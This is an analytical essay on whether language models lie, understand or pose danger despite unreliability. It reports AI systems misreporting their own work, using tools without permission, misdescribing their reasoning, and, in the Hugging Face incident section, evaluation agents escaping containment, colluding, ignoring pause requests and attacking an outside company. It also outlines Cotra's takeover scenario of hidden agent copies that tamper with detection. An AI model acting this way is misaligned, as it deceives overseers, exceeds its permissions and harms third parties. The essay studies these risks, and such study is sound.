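BullshitBench comes closest to testing for the vice that Frankfurt described. According to The Decoder, it consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 challenged only about 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power for reasoning, challenged about 35%. Peter Gostev of the model-comparison site Arena.ai suspects that reasoning models use the extra computation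 to rationalise the nonsense.

Anthropic's Claude models did best on BullshitBench. Like their rivals, they learn by predicting the next token, so next-token prediction alone can't explain why some models go along with nonsense more than others. Gostev thinks the difference comes from later training. If he is right, companies can change a chatbot's readiness to answer anything, even if no amount of training will make it care about the truth in the sense Hicks, Humphries and Slater mean.

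### Where a computer can check the answer

Errors matter less where software can catch them. A coding agent can run the program it has written, read the error message and try again. The model may still invent a function that doesn't exist, but the program will usually fail when it reaches that line. A chatbot's account of a historical event can't be tested this way.

Tests of coding ability use this advantage. In SWE-bench, one of Kalai and colleagues' ten popular tests, a model has to repair real software, and the repair counts as correct if the program then passes a set of automatic checks. These checks find only the faults their writers anticipated, so a poor repair can still pass. Artificial Analysis has added a stricter coding test to its index, FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether the software's maintainer would accept the change.

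In formal mathematics, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a language that a proof checker such as Lean can read. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results that have already passed the same check. A model can invent a theorem as easily as a court case, but Lean will reject a proof that relies on it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. If it does and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, whether or not the proof's author cared about truth.

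A proof that passes an automated check is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, so when a language model writes one, that is a serious problem for the claim that models only produce falsehoods. But it doesn't make the same model trustworthy about medicine or law, where a person has to do the checking and often doesn't.

### Whether models ever lie

If a model gets someone's birthday wrong, that is weak evidence of lying, because the model probably never learned the correct date. To identify a lie, researchers need evidence that the model's statement conflicts with what it would otherwise have said. They have to measure honesty (whether a model's statements match its beliefs) separately from accuracy (whether those beliefs are true).

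The MASK benchmark, which researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, separates lying from error in two steps. The researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it consistently gives as true. They then give it a reason to say otherwise, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation. If it contradicts its earlier answer, they count that as a lie, even if the earlier answer was mistaken. A model that sincerely repeats an outdated fact is honest but inaccurate. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many models would lie under pressure.

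This method treats a stable answer as a belief, which some philosophers would dispute, but it doesn't require the model to be conscious. Other evidence suggests the idea has some basis. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether a statement is accurate and how uncertain the model is. A model can therefore contain information that a statement is false and still produce it. A more practical objection is that MASK often gives the model a role in which someone wants it to mislead. Lying for an employer when told to is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model would lie on its own initiative.

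In a more recent case, a model reportedly misled its testers. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor had. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more cautiously that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

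Jain also complained about the model acting without permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model could carry on with a task without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Exceeding permissions is a serious fault in an agent, but it is deception only if the agent also hides it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, combined the two problems in a headline saying that the model "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission".

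"Lied" may still be the right word when an agent gives a false report about its own work. The text an agent works from normally includes a record of its actions, so ignorance is less likely to explain a false report than it is to explain a wrong birthday. But the agent may have lost track of a long record, or training may have rewarded reports of success so often that it produced one whatever had happened. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the false reports tended to conceal failures and forbidden actions, and whether the model gave a correct account when it had nothing to gain from a false one.

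The public evidence doesn't show that language models only produce lies. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. OpenAI took the results seriously enough to give up a planned product. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will investigate the cause, keep the same base model for future versions and train them further to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI is therefore treating the false reports as something that training can reduce, not as an unavoidable property of language models.

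Language models do often present falsehoods as facts, especially when they lack a piece of information and haven't been trained well enough to decline to answer. Frankfurt's word "bullshit" is defensible for this if it means only that a chatbot has no concern for the truth. Some models also make statements that conflict with their own information, and researchers can reasonably call that lying when they have tested for it. But language models don't produce only lies, since GPT-5.5 answered 57% of those 6,000 difficult questions correctly without looking anything up.

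## Does "it only predicts the next word" show that a model understands nothing?

The phrase doesn't show that a model understands nothing. It describes how a model produces text, one token at a time, and almost any computation could be used to choose those tokens. Whether a model understands anything depends on what it computes, which researchers can study, and on what people mean by "understand", which no experiment can settle. The linguists who made the best-known case against understanding based it on what models learn from, not on next-word prediction alone.

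### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to colleagues who described language models as understanding text. Their argument depends on two definitions. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as ink on paper, sounds or bytes. Meaning is the relation between those forms and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across, which concern something outside language. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a long attack on the theory, gives the definition in symbols:

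M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents they convey. When a woman in a stuffy room says "It's warm in here", her sentence is the expression, and her wish for someone to open the window is the intent. Her listener understands her if he infers that wish from her sentence. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

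They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns. Eventually it can predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

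The octopus handles small talk well. When A invents a catapult for throwing coconuts and asks B to build one, the octopus can't connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object. It may still pass for B by praising the idea, because B used to greet news that way and A will read sense into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and telegraphs B for advice. B never discussed anything like this, so the octopus can't send any useful advice.

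Bender and Koller conclude from the story that the octopus doesn't know what any of the words refer to. They also predict that its behaviour will expose this if a question is hard enough. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a paper on teaching the argument, summarises the prediction strongly, saying that more complicated queries would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding is.

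*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) quotes the claim that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", and criticises researchers who cited it and then proposed a better training technique as a remedy. If the claim is true, no technique that uses only text will help, and for the same reason no test score can refute it. Bender still held this position in 2026, when she and Inie wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

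That means evidence cannot test the claim, but it also limits what anyone can infer from it. If a machine could do a task flawlessly without understanding anything, its lack of understanding is no reason to expect it to do the task badly. Harper seems to draw that inference, since according to Piper's article in The Argument, he keeps promoting his essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. An employer choosing between a clerk and a program to process invoices may not care whether either understands them.

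Much of the prediction about behaviour has failed. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and judged from its replies that it could not solve the problem. They argued that no pure language model could. In the same year, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that a larger model trained only to predict text could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples.

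Gyges points out that some models trained only on text can also explain how to build a catapult. Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4 too, which had supposedly seen only text when researchers asked it to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top of them. The model was borrowing knowledge from people who had written about eggs and bears, as a defender of the octopus argument could point out, but most people's knowledge of what to do about a bear is borrowed too. Gyges suggests replacing the octopus, which had overheard only two people chatting, with a much cleverer creature that lives for a million years and reads every text message ever sent.

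Other critics questioned the set-up. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of communication. It accepts that a language model alone can't recognise a real bear or carry out instructions in the world, but argues that such a model could in principle master language much as people do. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) doubts that the story works as a test of understanding, because it has severe drawbacks like those of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

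### Whether meaning needs a world outside the text

Gyges also objects that the argument is circular. Bender and Koller define meaning as something that reaches outside language, observe that the training data consists of language, and conclude that it can't supply meaning. The conclusion follows only if one accepts the definition. Gyges adds that this theory, as far as anyone could test it, "has been falsified in every possible way". The predictions about catapults and arithmetic did fail, but a conclusion that is true by definition can't be falsified, and people can still accept the definition.

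Philosophers have other definitions of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways. The case that a model trained only on text grasps meaning is weak if meaning consists of reference alone. If meaning also includes sense, the paper says, a model's internal representations arguably carry some of it. Linguists in the distributional tradition go further and treat the words that usually appear around a word as part of its meaning, and training text is full of this information.

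People learn some meanings from words alone. Gyges's examples are group theory (a branch of algebra) and habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention), which few people learn about by being imprisoned. A defender of Bender and Koller could answer that a law student can connect "habeas corpus" to "court" and "prison", and those words to buildings she has seen, whereas a model trained only on text can connect words only to other words.

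In slides for a medical audience, Bender also argues that babies need interaction to learn a language and that television or radio alone isn't enough. This is good evidence about babies but weak evidence about what a machine could learn from text, because a baby hears far less language than a model reads and the two learn in different ways.

### What the stochastic parrots paper claimed

Bender brought the argument to a much larger audience in a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the costs of ever larger models and the biases in their training data. Lin describes its phrase "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and synthetic text, of which the claim about meaning was only one part. The paper takes that claim from Bender and Koller. "Stochastic" means random but with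 a definite pattern over many trials. *In defense of stochastic parrots* compares it to poker, where players can't predict a single deal but can work out how often a pair of aces will turn up.

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer who respects the paper, examined its definition line by line in his newsletter *Cybernetic Forests* in October 2026. According to the paper, a language model's text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio agrees that the text has no intent behind it, because the model has no message of its own to send. He also agrees that no model of the world lies behind it, in the sense that the text reflects how people talk and not the current state of things. He finds the claim about readers hardest to accept, because developers use human ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader.

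He considers a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left the station. He argues that the lookup makes the chatbot more useful, but that the model still receives the information about the train as text. That is true in this example, but a person who checks the timetable on a phone also receives the information as text. Bender and Koller think the difference is that the person has seen trains.

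But current models learn from more than text. Gyges points out that since GPT-4, developers have also trained the leading models on images, and often on sound and video. They also reward models for code that runs and proofs that pass a check. Bender and Koller themselves wrote that a system given form together with data that connects it to something else could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represents the speaker's intent. One of their examples was Java code with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code does what it should. By that standard, a model trained on such tests has some access to what Java means. It doesn't follow that the model has the same access to what grief means, since unit tests don't cover it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* warned in 2021 that Bender and Koller's argument doesn't justify any strong prediction about models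 that learn from more than text.

Mitchell and Bender each wrote about the phrase "stochastic parrot" again in 2026. Mitchell's post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, separates language models from the AI systems that companies build around them, and she doesn't count those systems as parrots. She also defends the phrase because it guards against a mistake in reasoning. Fluent language usually comes from an intelligent person, so people assume that a model that writes fluently is intelligent. The 2021 paper did include this warning, but a model could still have some understanding even if people credit it with understanding for a bad reason.

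Bender has conceded less. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), published in February, she said that language models only manipulate form and imitate the way people use language. In November she said in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that readers can't help imagining a mind behind the text, but that no such mind exists. She blames companies for strengthening the illusion, for example by having chatbots call themselves "I" and by showing the same moving dots that appear when a friend is typing. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives her some support on this point, since a short video that presented language models as companions led people to attribute more of a mind to them.

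Some of Bender's statements go well beyond the octopus argument. In November 2024, she gave a lecture at Harvey Mudd College called *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Many researchers would agree that a model without tools doesn't check its words against the world, if that is what she meant. But the comparison with the toy is wrong. Even Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who call ChatGPT a bullshitter, accepted in 2024 that it can be more accurate than chance.

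### Piper's reply and what her reader got right

Piper based her reply to Harper on what developers do after pretraining. In The Argument, she describes asking GPT-2, a base model, a second time who was president in 1880, now requesting the answer in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 again continued her text instead of answering, and produced a passage about a Mrs Taylor and her old documents. Claude wrote a poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes, then criticised the poem's clichés and rhythm when Piper asked it to. She concludes that current chatbots are not simply next-token predictors, and that almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from the work developers do after pretraining.

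A reader replied under the article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of production. The reader argued that post-training and then the company's hidden instructions shift the probabilities, but that almost all of the information was already in the base model. Lin agrees about the mechanism.

The reader is right about the output, but this fact says very little about what a model can do. The chain rule of probability shows why:

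P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a whole text of *n* tokens. The right side multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The equation holds for any way of writing, including a careful historian's. If we knew how likely the historian was to write each possible text, we could use the equation to calculate next-token probabilities, and a machine that used them would write exactly like her, one token at a time. So "it predicts the next token" doesn't rule out any piece of writing. What matters is how a model arrives at its probabilities. For instance, to give a high probability to the right answer to a long sum, it needs some way of doing the sum or remembering the answer.

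Piper is right that post-training changes what the probabilities are for. In pretraining, they are estimates of what a writer would put next. After developers reward the model for correct answers, they are more like preferences about what to write, and "prediction" becomes an odd name for them. In an agent, they can also determine which commands the software runs.

Her demonstration compares a small, old base model with a large, new chatbot. Because the two differ in size and pretraining as well as post-training, it doesn't show that post-training supplies most of the intelligence. A fair test would compare the same model before and after post-training. GPT-3's arithmetic suggests that a large base model can do a lot without post-training when the prompt makes clear what should come next.

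Piper also asks how a machine that only produces likely text can write unlikely text on request. A pure predictor could do this too, because surprising text is the likely continuation of an instruction to write something surprising. Her broader point still holds, since following the instruction requires some grasp of which words would be surprising.

### Mistakes in both directions

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, tries to avoid treating a model as either a parrot or a mind. He distinguishes a model's pretraining from the product people use, and its learned probabilities from any single text generated from them. He also distinguishes what the weights contain from what is in the current conversation or outside storage, and skill at a task from agency, which would involve beliefs and aims of the model's own. He uses these distinctions to diagnose six common beliefs, two of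 which come in opposite versions.

| Belief | What is right about it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models are just autocomplete or stochastic parrots | Pretraining teaches next-token prediction | Post-training, tools and the rest of the product |
| They give the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are common | Prompts and settings change which text comes out |
| They only repeat memorised text | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
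| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | Products may save conversations and reuse them |
| Post-training is a removable filter | Companies do add separate filters | Post-training changes the weights themselves |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill doesn't prove agency, and a lack of agency doesn't prove a lack of skill |

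The belief about averages confuses what a model has learned with what one product tends to write. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Software can choose among them in different ways without changing the model's weights. If it always takes the likeliest word, the other two never appear. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, they appear in 40% of cases. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to total 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the three words have chances of about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they have chances of about 47%, 33% and 19%.

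Lin attributes bland replies mostly to companies' choices, such as low temperature settings and training that favours cautious phrasing. Developers can also deliberately search for unusual output. In the FunSearch project, a language model proposed many solutions to mathematical problems and a separate program scored them, a process that produced new mathematical constructions. However, everyday use gives the belief some support. Lin cites a study in which stories written with a model's help were individually more creative but more similar to one another.

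The last belief in the table covers both people who overstate how human models are and people who dismiss them. Someone who thinks a chatbot has stable beliefs and feelings because it writes warm, fluent replies in the first person is mistaking a writing style for evidence of a mind. Lin puts claims that current models can form attachments, or are already artificial general intelligence, in the same category. Someone who says a model can't have any access to meaning because it has no body and only predicts tokens makes the opposite mistake.

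Lin prefers to ask about functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across different tasks. Researchers can test this by changing a problem's wording or circumstances and seeing whether the model still solves it. He thinks current models have substantial functional understanding in limited areas, but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would require.

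Defining understanding functionally gives researchers something to measure, but Bender would probably say that it answers a different question. She doesn't define understanding by what a system can do, so a system could pass every functional test and still understand nothing in her sense. Lin can call "no understanding at all" a misconception only because he uses the functional definition, and he acknowledges that his framework doesn't settle whether models genuinely understand.

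His approach is more useful when someone has to decide what to do with a model. He cites a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those using conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each patient separately before the AI combined their assessments. These doctors were 82–85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. A hospital could not have worked this out by deciding whether GPT-4 understands language or only imitates it.

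### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers can also examine how a model arrives at its probabilities. David Bau of Northeastern University told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that much of this work comes down to two questions, what information a network's internal activity contains and what the network uses it for. A network may contain information that it never uses, so to answer the second question, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes to match.

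In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but it learned to make legal moves. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could work out which squares were empty and whose disc was on each of the others. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model began to choose moves that were legal on the altered board. It had built something like a board from the lists of moves and was using it to choose its own. This is strong evidence that a sequence predictor can represent a world, although this model had never seen a disc, and Othello has only 64 squares and a few strict rules.

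Evidence from larger models suggests that text carries information about the visible world too. Gyges cites work by Huh and colleagues in which networks trained on text, images or sound organised information in similar ways, and more so as they grew. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the numbers that stand for words in a language model precisely onto those that stand for visual concepts in a vision model, and so find the right visual concept from text alone. But the researchers have access to both models when they make that map, whereas an octopus that had only the words, arranged in the same pattern, still wouldn't know which word meant coconuts.

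*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke down the model's internal activity into features, patterns that people can often interpret, such as one that is active for the word "rabbit". They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it added a line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", both possible rhymes for "grab it", were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, though a model that was improvising would not have needed a rhyme until the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

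A model that emits one token at a time can settle on a word well before it gets there, so it is a mistake to take "it only predicts the next word" to mean that the model never looks further ahead. Bender and Koller could accept this result and keep their argument, because a plan to reach a rhyme concerns the sounds of words, which they count as form. The experiment also doesn't show that the model felt anything about the rabbit or wanted to write a poem. Anthropic was studying its own product, and its researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

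The same paper traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the answer's size while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The model had memorised sums of single digits, as people do, but it calculated this answer. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which wasn't the method they had observed. A model can evidently use a method that works and still describe it falsely, so its explanations are poor evidence of what it understands.

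Some critics of AI accept that models may understand a little and consider this a reason for more caution. Mawhorter (2026), in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, writes that a real parrot offered a cracker can know what the word refers to and answer according to whether it wants one. With the right training, it could also recite an investment banker's lines to a customer without any idea of what a share is. Mawhorter then imagines a cybernetic parrot that remembers billions of conversations. To choose among so many replies, it might have to respond to what the customer's words about shares mean, in which case some real communication would take place.

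Unlike Bender, Mawhorter allows that rules learned purely from form could come to refer to real things. He worries that the parrot would understand some parts of the conversation, in its own alien way, and merely imitate others, and that the customer would struggle to tell which was which. A well-meaning adviser who got lost would usually ask a question, but a language model almost always carries on as if it had understood. Mawhorter advises against consulting the cybernetic parrot at all without serious extenuating circumstances. That seems too strict for a programmer who can test the code, but it is reasonable for someone investing a pension, who may not discover a mistake for twenty years.

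## If language models are unreliable, are they therefore harmless?

A language model can make things up, understand nothing and still do serious harm if people connect it to something important. Unreliability reduces some dangers, especially those that depend on a long plan succeeding, but increases others.

People who dismiss warnings about AI because chatbots invent things usually reason like this:

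1. Language models make things up and don't understand what they write.
2. Therefore, warnings that AI could do serious harm are hype.

The argument that unreliable language models are harmless assumes that a system can't do serious harm if it makes things up or lacks understanding. Few people state this assumption, and counterexamples are easy to find. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) compares AI agents to viruses, which attack the body in complex, coordinated ways. The column was warning readers not to describe agents as if they had wishes, but viruses also show that something without a mind can do great harm.

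People who infer that unreliable models are harmless also confuse how useful a system is with how dangerous it is. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at Boston University, answer critics who think language models are too unreliable for serious intellectual work. They reply that the models should be compared with the help a person could otherwise get, and that a careful user can check what matters. Even if the critics were right, it would only follow that people should use chatbots less. Kumar and colleagues separately discuss mass unemployment, unchecked power and human extinction as worries that deserve attention whether or not chatbots are good research assistants.

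### What an argument about loss of control needs

People lose control of an AI system in the active sense only under roughly four conditions. The system must be able to act on the world through tools, such as a command line or an internet connection. It must work towards a result and keep trying when something gets in the way. That result, or the way the system pursues it, must differ from what people wanted. And people must fail to notice or be unable to stop it in time.

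A system can meet these conditions without telling the truth or understanding words in Bender and Koller's sense, but it does have to be competent. A sceptic could therefore argue that today's agents fail too often to do anything terrible. That is a much better argument, but it applies to particular systems at a particular time, and a chatbot inventing a court case is little evidence for it.

Unreliability lowers the risk from long plans that a single mistake would ruin. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step plan about 36% of the time and a 100-step plan about 0.6% of the time. A scheme to deceive a company's staff for months might be like the 100-step plan, since one slip could expose it.

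Repeated attempts can cancel that protection. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, 700 independent attempts have about a 98% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which can lower the odds, but agents that share what they learn can raise them. The risk depends mainly on whether a failed attempt has consequences. A hacker can see at once whether a command worked and, if it didn't, can usually try another, so a hacking agent can correct its errors much as a coding agent does.

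Unreliability raises the risk when people depend on a system's answers. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives an example. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. The tool wasn't a language model, but any system that people trust too much poses the same danger. Passive loss of control could also begin this way, with people handing decisions to machines that aren't good enough to make them.

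Erratic behaviour is also harder to catch in tests. Kapoor and Narayanan have proposed that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). An agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to plan around than one that fails just as often but unpredictably. Tests can also miss misconduct that happens only occasionally. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. At that average rate of 8%, someone who ran the exercise ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing no such action. The models differed greatly, though, and 17 of the 19 unsanctioned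 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best public test of whether unreliable models are harmless. OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to communicate with each other and get online, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the evaluation.

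Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gave a higher count, putting the number of collaborating agents in the thousands. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent joined the attack. That small share is not very reassuring, because it was enough for the attack and many of the other agents may never have seen the messages.

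An unreliable model can still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, was very unreliable as a source of facts, with a hallucination rate of 92% in Artificial Analysis's test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the break-in, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data from Hugging Face and made it public. The investigators then used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the records, and MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the model repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and was overconfident.

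The agents' mistakes made the attack worse in one way and limited it in another. Many had already worked out the answer to their test but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues think most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI says its version of the software did not check their methods, so the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. A better-informed agent might have submitted its answer and stopped. But some agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, so a more competent group could have done more damage.

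OpenAI had also given the agents tasks that were very hard to abandon. None of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. When people who warn about loss of control say an AI has a goal, they mean this kind of persistence, which doesn't require the agent to care about anything.

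The agents also had information about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then gave the goal as a reason to continue. A model can therefore produce the correct judgement about what it may do and then act against it, although such text isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached a decision, as the example of Claude's arithmetic shows. A reader who commented on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong singled out an agent that called the operation malicious and refused to take part, and wanted that agent's name put on record.

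The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. Their data also lacked a small part of the agents' activity. The main facts don't depend on this report alone, since Hugging Face itself detected the attack.

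### What the attack shows about extinction

The attack shows that even unreliable models, acting as agents, can pursue a goal outside the limits their developer set, work together without permission and harm an outsider before the developer notices. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in its account.

The incident doesn't show that AI is likely to kill everyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they wanted to hurt people. They did not prevent OpenAI from stopping the tests and locking away the main model's weights. The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and told the models to act like hackers. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites security experts who thought the agent might not have got out without a weakness in the test environment. To cause human extinction,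 a system would also need to survive attempts to shut it down, gain lasting control of important resources and use them in a way that killed people everywhere. The incident provides some evidence about the early steps toward extinction but almost none about the later ones.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when she compares it with the cheating known six months earlier. The earlier cheating involved single agents editing tests so that their work would pass. In July, hundreds of agents worked on shared projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

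Cotra describes how a takeover might follow. In her scenario, agents secretly keep a copy of themselves running inside the AI company and tamper with the systems that would detect it. Staff go on supplying computing power and handing over more of the company's work, including the development of newer models, which the hidden agents recruit. Once governments and armies depend on these models, the agents could seize power. Each step is conceivable, but the later ones rest on assumptions about how much people will delegate and how long they will fail to notice what the agents are doing. Cotra acknowledges that the July agents weren't trying hard to hide from people.

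Her "more than 50%" is an impression, because nobody knows how long the path is. Someone could agree with her about every fact and still say 5%. At the end of August she also predicted that frontier agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months. That prediction is more useful because it can be checked when the six months end in February 2027. Readers who commented on her post doubted other parts of the story. One listed ways an AI might take over, from robots to nuclear weapons, and thought most would be unavailable that soon. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't tested its models on machines with no internet connection.

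### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some people concluded that OpenAI had staged or exaggerated the attack to advertise its models. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, shared a commentary headlined with the question of whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". A columnist wrote in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that people on the social network Bluesky had replied to him with the same theory. The theory is a version of the older suspicion that companies talk up AI's dangers to attract funding.

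The order of events counts heavily against a staged attack. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and the company admitted its role on 21 July. A company that wanted to show off its technology would be unlikely to let its victim announce the attack. Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue called the attack unprecedented, although he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe near zero and has no obvious reason to help OpenAI frighten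 people.

Platformer's columnist concedes that a milder theory is more reasonable, in which OpenAI had a real security failure and then described it in a way that made its models sound impressive. He doubts that the benefit to OpenAI would outweigh the damage from admitting that it couldn't control them, though he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor that also warns about AI. The theory is hard to rule out, because companies choose their words, and "warning shot" sounds better than "we left a dangerous test running for days". That possibility gives readers a good reason to prefer independent accounts to the company's, and to support giving investigators more access than OpenAI allowed.

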